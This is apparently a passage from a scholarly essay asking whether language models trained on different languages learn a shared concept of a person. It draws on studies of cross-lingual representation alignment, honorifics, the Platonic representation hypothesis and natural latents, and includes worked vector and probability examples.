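The model trained on translated instructions still had some of the local knowledge. Adding the local vector to one of its middle layers raised its accuracy on local questions from 46.9% to 48.1%, with almost no loss on facts. Models with stronger alignment recovered less, and Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural detail is permanently lost. This goes further than the evidence, because another method might recover what their steering could not.

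None of their questions concerned persons. But if alignment affects the concept of a person in the same way, a model could treat persons alike in Korean and English because its developers trained it to, even if it had learned different conceptions from text in the two languages. Anyone testing the convergence hypothesis on a commercial chatbot should therefore also test a version from before this training, if the developer will provide one.

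### Words that resist alignment

Some words may have no good match in another language for training to find. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that this is true of honorifics, which mark respect or rank, and of several other kinds of expression. One of their examples is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work. Its meaning depends on the speakers' relative rank and on who owes whom a favour. A model that translates it as "good job" every time loses these differences.

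Hsieh and Lian represent a word by its "usage cloud", the set of activations from all the sentences that contain it. A faithful map from a Mandarin cloud to an English one has to meet two conditions. The centres of the clouds must match, and uses close together in Mandarin must stay close together in English. If no map meets both conditions closely enough, the words are unalignable. They argue that most translation tests check only something like the first condition.

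The definition works only if the map must send each Mandarin use to an actual English use. If the map could send a use to any point, a researcher could shift all the Mandarin points together until their centre matched the English centre. The shift would preserve every use's neighbours, so every pair of words would count as alignable.

A Korean speaker normally adds the honorific *-si-* to the verb out of respect when she says that her grandfather has arrived, but not when she says that a dog has. English verbs have no such marker, so the English translation loses this distinction. The choice mostly expresses a person's rank, but it is also evidence about who counts as a person. Researchers could check whether a model writing in Korean uses *-si-* for ancestors, spirits or an AI system, which an English test couldn't show.

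Hsieh and Lian make an argument about honorifics but do not measure them. In their one experiment, they fine-tuned neurons that seemed specific to Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan. This showed no clear advantage over fine-tuning random neurons, and this result has little bearing on honorifics.

Wierzbicka could also reply that English speakers can explain what *-si-* expresses in a sentence or two, even though they have no single word for it. If so, unalignable words show that languages combine ideas about persons into words differently, but not that their speakers have different concepts.

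### What would a blended concept look like?

Matching centres is also a poor way to tell a common concept from a blend. The following illustration uses invented vectors, not measurements from a model. Suppose that English and Chinese text each give rise to a vector for "person" with a length of 1. Half of each vector, by squared length, is common to both languages. The other half belongs to one language only, and the two separate parts are at right angles:

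English = √½ · common + √½ · English part

Chinese = √½ · common + √½ · Chinese part

The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.5. Now suppose that a model's training text is 90% English and 10% Chinese, and that its vector for "person" is the weighted average:

blend = 0.9 · English + 0.1 · Chinese

The squared length of the blend is 0.9² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.91, so

similarity to English = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) / √0.91 = 0.996

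similarity to Chinese = (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) / √0.91 = 0.577

The table compares this blend with three other vectors the model might have:

| The model's vector | Similarity to English | Similarity to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 90% English, 10% Chinese | 0.996 | 0.577 |
| 50% English, 50% Chinese | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Common part only | 0.707 | 0.707 |

It would be very hard to tell the 90/10 blend from the English conception by measuring similarity to English. The difference between 1.000 and 0.996 is smaller than the difference between Yoo and colleagues' two English versions of the assistant axis, so it would be lost in noise. Similarity to Chinese would be more informative.

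The 50/50 blend is equally similar to both languages, and so is the common part alone. Equal similarity therefore doesn't prove convergence. The blend also contains the parts specific to English and Chinese, which could affect the model's answers about ancestors or companies.

A blend can also give different answers in different languages if the language of the prompt changes the weights. Suppose a Chinese prompt changes them from 90/10 to 80/20. This doubles the weight of the Chinese part, which might be enough to change the advice given to an eldest child. But the two blends have a similarity of 0.995, so nearly any comparison of activations would suggest that the model used the same representation in both languages.

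Adding more languages makes a blend harder to distinguish from the common part, because the languages' separate parts tend to average out. If 20 languages each had a separate part of this kind and contributed equally, the blend would have a similarity of 0.976 to the common part.

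## Would models trained separately on each language arrive at the same concept?

Shared features in a model trained on 20 languages at once are weak evidence that those languages share a concept of a person, because the model's limited capacity encourages it to reuse features anyway. The languages may also share pieces of vocabulary, such as names and numerals. Zhou and Salhan (2025) note in *Linguistic Universals* that shared vocabularies and parameters help multilingual models align languages. Even Harrasse and colleagues' model trained without English used one set of parameters for its four languages.

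Separate models, each trained on one language, don't have this problem. If a French model and a Chinese model arranged persons, companies and bears in the same way, the explanation would have to lie in the texts, the world they describe or the models' general design. Researchers have compared such models on grammar, ordinary sentences and capital cities, but apparently not yet on persons.

### The same steps in English and Chinese

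*The Same but Different* compares GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a small version of CPM, which has the same architecture but was trained on Chinese. The task was to complete sentences like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

Earlier work had found how GPT-2 does this. Some of its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, detect that "Susan" occurs twice. Others reduce attention to "Susan", and a third group copies the remaining name. The researchers looked for these steps in both models by replacing the activity of one head at a time with its activity on an altered sentence and measuring how much the answer changed.

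Both models used nearly the same steps, though GPT-2 gave the right name the higher score 99.5% of the time and CPM only 84.5%. The steps differed in small ways. For example, GPT-2 had heads that lowered the scores of the names, while CPM had a head that lowered the score of the repeated name and took its information from an earlier step.

This shows that two models can learn the same method from different languages without sharing any parameters. But the method only finds a name that hasn't been repeated and copies it. It would presumably work just as well if Mary were the name of a dog or a ship, so it isn't evidence that the models share a concept of a person. The task also has an obvious efficient solution, which makes agreement more likely than on a question like whether a river has rights.

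The study also tested verbs, which change in the past tense in English but not in Chinese. The multilingual model Qwen2 used mostly the same circuit for both languages in a task about past events, but it used an extra attention head and some additional layers to produce the English past-tense form.

### Matching features between separate models

Zhou and Salhan proposed a more general comparison in 2025, using the Goldfish models, a family of small models that covers 350 languages with a separate model for each. They planned to train an SAE on every layer of each model and run translations of the same sentences through the models. They would then pair each feature in one language with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total correlation:

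alignment = average correlation between paired features

Zhou and Salhan planned to count a cluster of matched features as universal if it appeared in at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages, depending on how strict they wanted to be. They expected to find universal features for punctuation, numerals and similar structural marks. Their paper describes the plan but reports no results, and none seem to have appeared since.

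The design would need another control, a second SAE trained on the same French model, before anyone used it to study the concept of a person. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features, so a French "person" feature might have no good Chinese match for reasons unrelated to language. The planned controls shuffle features and sentences, which shows how much matching occurs by chance. The second SAE would show how much matching to expect when the language hasn't changed.

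### Rotating one model into another

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared whole activations instead. They used nine Goldfish models, one per language, which gave 36 language pairs. They first used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the models' patterns of similarity between sentences. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for sentences paired with their translations and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. English and German scored 0.82, and Chinese and Arabic 0.64. Languages with similar grammar tended to align better, and alignment increased with the amount of training text.

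The Goldfish models all have much the same design, so the researchers repeated the test on five larger models from different groups, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average was 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs.

CKA doesn't show how to convert one model's activations into another's, so they also looked for a way to do this. They fitted a rotation W to make the English activations X match the French activations Y as closely as possible:

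minimise ‖XW − Y‖², where WᵀW = I

The condition on the right prevents W from stretching or bending anything, so all distances and angles in the English model stay the same. Applying W is like turning one map of a city until its streets line up with those on another. If companies were much closer to persons in the French model than in the English one, no rotation could remove the difference.

The researchers fitted the rotations on about 4,000 translated sentences for each pair of languages and tested them on about 1,000 others. After rotation, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% before. Accuracy fell to 77.5% when they added the sentences used for fitting, which made the pool of candidates about five times as large. Rotation reduced the squared error from 2.26 to 0.69, but the remaining error means that much of the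 detail in the two models still didn't match. A difference between two conceptions of a person could be part of that mismatch.

In the last experiment, the researchers gave the German model "The capital of France is" in German and replaced its activations for "France" with rotated English activations for another country, such as Japan. This raised the probability of the other country's capital in 85% of cases. Random activations did so about half the time, and activations from the German model itself did so 98% of the time. For French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated activations also worked clearly better than chance.

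In the German experiment, Zhou and colleagues counted a success whenever the inserted activations made "Tokyo" more likely, even if the model still preferred "Paris". Their claim that this flipped the model's prediction is therefore too strong. The result does show that the German model can use information from an English model, even though the two never shared parameters or training batches.

A researcher could adapt this method to the concept of a person by fitting the rotation on sentences about weather, trade and sport, then applying it to sentences about newborns, companies, ancestors and bears. If these sentences landed much further from their translations than other sentences of similar length and difficulty, the two models would probably represent those entities differently. The researcher would need sentences originally written in each language, not just translations from English.

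### Which meanings line up?

Averages over ordinary sentences don't show whether languages agree more on some subjects than others. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They used word embeddings, in effect very simple monolingual models, trained separately on each language's Wikipedia.

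A word's alignment between two languages measures how well its similarities to its 100 nearest neighbours in one language correlate with the similarities between the translated words in the other. The calculation is done in both directions and the two results are averaged. In English, for instance, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful" and 0.51 to "delicate". The French equivalents have similarities of only 0.22 and 0.20 to *beau*, which lowers the alignment.

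| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

Comparing English with English, using two different collections of text, gave an average alignment of only 0.53, so the score for "dog" was fairly good. Computed alignment also correlated only moderately (0.33) with people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate.

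Words for relatives, such as "daughter", "son" and "aunt", are close to the concept of a person, and they align well across languages. Thompson and colleagues explain this by the few contrasts, such as sex and generation, that organise these words and make their relations to each other similar in most languages. The high alignment may therefore be weaker support for the convergence hypothesis than it looks. The Ojibwa word for "grandfather" would probably also align well with the English one, because it is related to the words for "grandmother" and "father" in much the same way, but the alignment would not show that Ojibwa speakers also use the word for the Thunder Birds.

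Languages whose speakers had more customs in common also aligned better overall, even after the researchers accounted for geography and shared ancestry. Agreement on kinship terms was high, but it tended to be higher between communities that settle and organise themselves in similar ways (correlation 0.28).

Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that across 35 languages, meanings varied less within a subject area than between areas. Languages might therefore agree on how a daughter is related to an aunt, but agree less on how people are related to animals or the weather. This finding matters more for disputed cases, such as whether a bear or a thunderstorm is a person, because they involve relations between subject areas.

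Lewis et al. found that concrete meanings vary less between languages than abstract ones, but Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between concreteness and variation. If Lewis et al. are right, the good results for lemons and books are a poor guide to "person", which is much more abstract.

### Do all models converge on one picture of reality?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from text and others from images. If this is right, monolingual models should converge too, since French and Chinese texts describe the same world.

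Their main evidence used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. A researcher gives an image model some pictures and a language model the captions, then finds the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model:

score = number of neighbours in both lists / k

If three of the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a car have captions that are also among the ten nearest to the photograph's caption, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models scored higher when paired with image models.

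Three papers from 2026 narrow the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher on similarity by chance. Some measures, including CKA, give higher scores when activations contain more numbers, even for unrelated data. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the items, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

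Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing true translations with shuffled sentences. The shuffled score in the middle layer was 0.41 for English and Amharic and 0.24 for English and Swahili, although the scores for true translations were almost the same. Without the shuffled scores, Amharic would have seemed as well aligned with English as Swahili.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question how detailed the remaining agreement is. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 captioned pictures. Two models might both place a truck nearest to a car because a collection that small contains no other car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The image model might now place the car nearest to another car photographed from the same angle, and the language model might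 place it nearest to a caption about the same make of car. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

This criticism applies less to comparisons between two text models, because agreement between models trained on the same kind of data persisted in the larger collections. But the models in each pair were not trained on different languages, and the fall from 88.7% to 77.5% in Zhou and colleagues' translation test suggests that more candidates make the task harder for monolingual models too.

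*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a stronger version of convergence than Gröger and colleagues do. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, then counted how many links two models had in common. More capable models shared more links, so the agreement extended beyond small neighbourhoods. The agreement was weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match.

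The distances between concepts could determine how a model handles disputed cases. Two models might both link "company" to "person", but only one might place them close enough together to write that a company can be wronged.

Language models from different companies have a lot in common, enough that one set of features can describe several of them. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one feature dictionary for four models, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as a separate dictionary for each model did. But the training rewarded features that worked in all four models, and all four processed the same passages, so the study doesn't show that models trained separately on different languages would learn the same features.

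### Is "person" a natural concept?

If separate models did find the same concept of a person, one explanation would be that the world makes the concept useful. This idea underlies the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher. It holds that very different minds will learn many of the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that helps to predict other parts.

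Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this must happen. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two observations and Λ is one agent's hidden variable. Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions, at least approximately. First, it accounts for everything the observations have in common:

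P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) · P(x₂ | Λ)

Second, either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. If the other agent's variable also accounts for everything the observations have in common, it must contain the information in Λ, so the first agent's concept can be translated into the second agent's terms.

"Human being" comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Someone who hears a voice and someone who finds footprints can both tell that a human being has been there. Once they know this, hearing the voice would help little in predicting the footprints, except perhaps by indicating the person's age and sex. This may be why Geertz thought all peoples distinguish human beings from rocks and rainstorms.

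A person's standing is harder to fit into this scheme. A newborn's cry doesn't reveal whether she has rights unless we also have a view about which beings have them. The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions. Birchstick expected the bear to understand what he told it, and most English speakers would not expect that. An English model and an Ojibwa model would predict different sentences about bears, so the theorem would not guarantee that either could translate the other's concept.

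Someone who accepts Taylor's view could reply that the capacities that give a person standing are observable. Thought, language and self-control tend to occur together, so a concept based on them might be natural. On Menkiti's view, standing comes from a community's recognition. The concept of a person could still be natural for predicting behaviour within that community, since a person's standing would show in how others greet, judge and bury her. But a model trained on text from a community with other customs would have different behaviour to predict.

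### Other reasons for agreement

Agreement between separate models could have several causes, and only one of them is that the concept is natural in Wentworth's sense.

| Cause | What we would expect if it explains the agreement |
|---|---|
| Translated or copied text | The models agree less when researchers remove translations |
| Human biology and social needs | The models still agree without translations, especially about ordinary adults |
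| Similar design and training | Models with very different designs agree less |
| A natural category | Minds with different bodies and needs find the concept too |

Copying is the easiest of these to underestimate. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines of training text for each of their nine main languages and found at most 0.1% English outside the English collection, so direct contact with English probably doesn't explain their results. But the check only identified the language of each line, so a French translation of an English novel counts as French. For many smaller languages, the Bible is among the longest texts available. Models trained separately on such languages could agree about souls, angels and God because missionaries had translated the same book.

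Researchers could estimate the effect of translation by training two models on equal amounts of French, one on translations and one on text that French speakers wrote themselves. If the model trained on translations represented persons much more like an English model did, translation would explain part of the agreement. This experiment would be difficult for languages with little original writing.

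Human biology and social life could produce agreement without any copying. People everywhere depend on each other's promises, need to know who is angry with them, and raise children who can't look after themselves, so every language would need ways to talk about beings who feel, intend and keep their word. This would support the convergence hypothesis, but the shared concept might reflect only the needs of one social species. Evidence from language models can't distinguish this explanation from naturalness, because humans wrote nearly all the text the models learn from, and other models wrote most of the rest.

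The design of the models can't fully explain the alignment, because Zhou and colleagues used the same models for translations and shuffled sentences, and only the translations aligned well. Still, all their models were transformers trained to predict the next token, and this shared design might favour simple, frequent patterns over rare ones. The models could then represent farmers similarly across languages but miss how people write about ancestors in each language.

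### Could every language be wrong?

Training text describes typical persons much more often than disputed ones. Models trained separately on French and Māori would both learn mostly from text about adults who talk, work and marry, and could represent those adults in nearly the same way. That similarity would not show how either model represents the Whanganui River, which New Zealand law has recognised as a legal person since 2017 and which Whanganui Māori regard as an ancestor. Defining a person as any human being or as anyone who belongs to the family would include the adults equally well, but only the second definition would include the river.

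Even if the models agreed about the river, they could all be wrong. Agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Take a yes-or-no question about whether some being has moral standing, with both answers equally likely at the start. Suppose the texts in each of five languages have an independent 70% chance of supporting the right answer, and all five agree. The odds that they are right are then

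(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

If four of the languages had copied the fifth, the odds that their shared answer was right would be only 7 to 3. If each language had just a 40% chance of being right, because the writers all benefited from the wrong answer, agreement would make the shared answer less likely to be right, with odds of about 8 to 1 against it.

The last case is realistic. For much of recorded history, writers in many languages treated slavery as normal. Models trained separately on ancient Greek and classical Latin would probably agree that one human being could own another, and enslaved people left few texts that might have taught the models otherwise. Animals have left no texts at all, so if models in every language agreed that nobody wrongs a pig by eating it, they might have learned either a moral truth or a belief that suits the people who wrote the text.

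Some philosophers would deny that a whole community can be wrong about who is a person, because they think its practices settle the matter. They would have to say that slaves lacked the standing of persons wherever law and custom denied it to them, but most people now think those communities were wrong.
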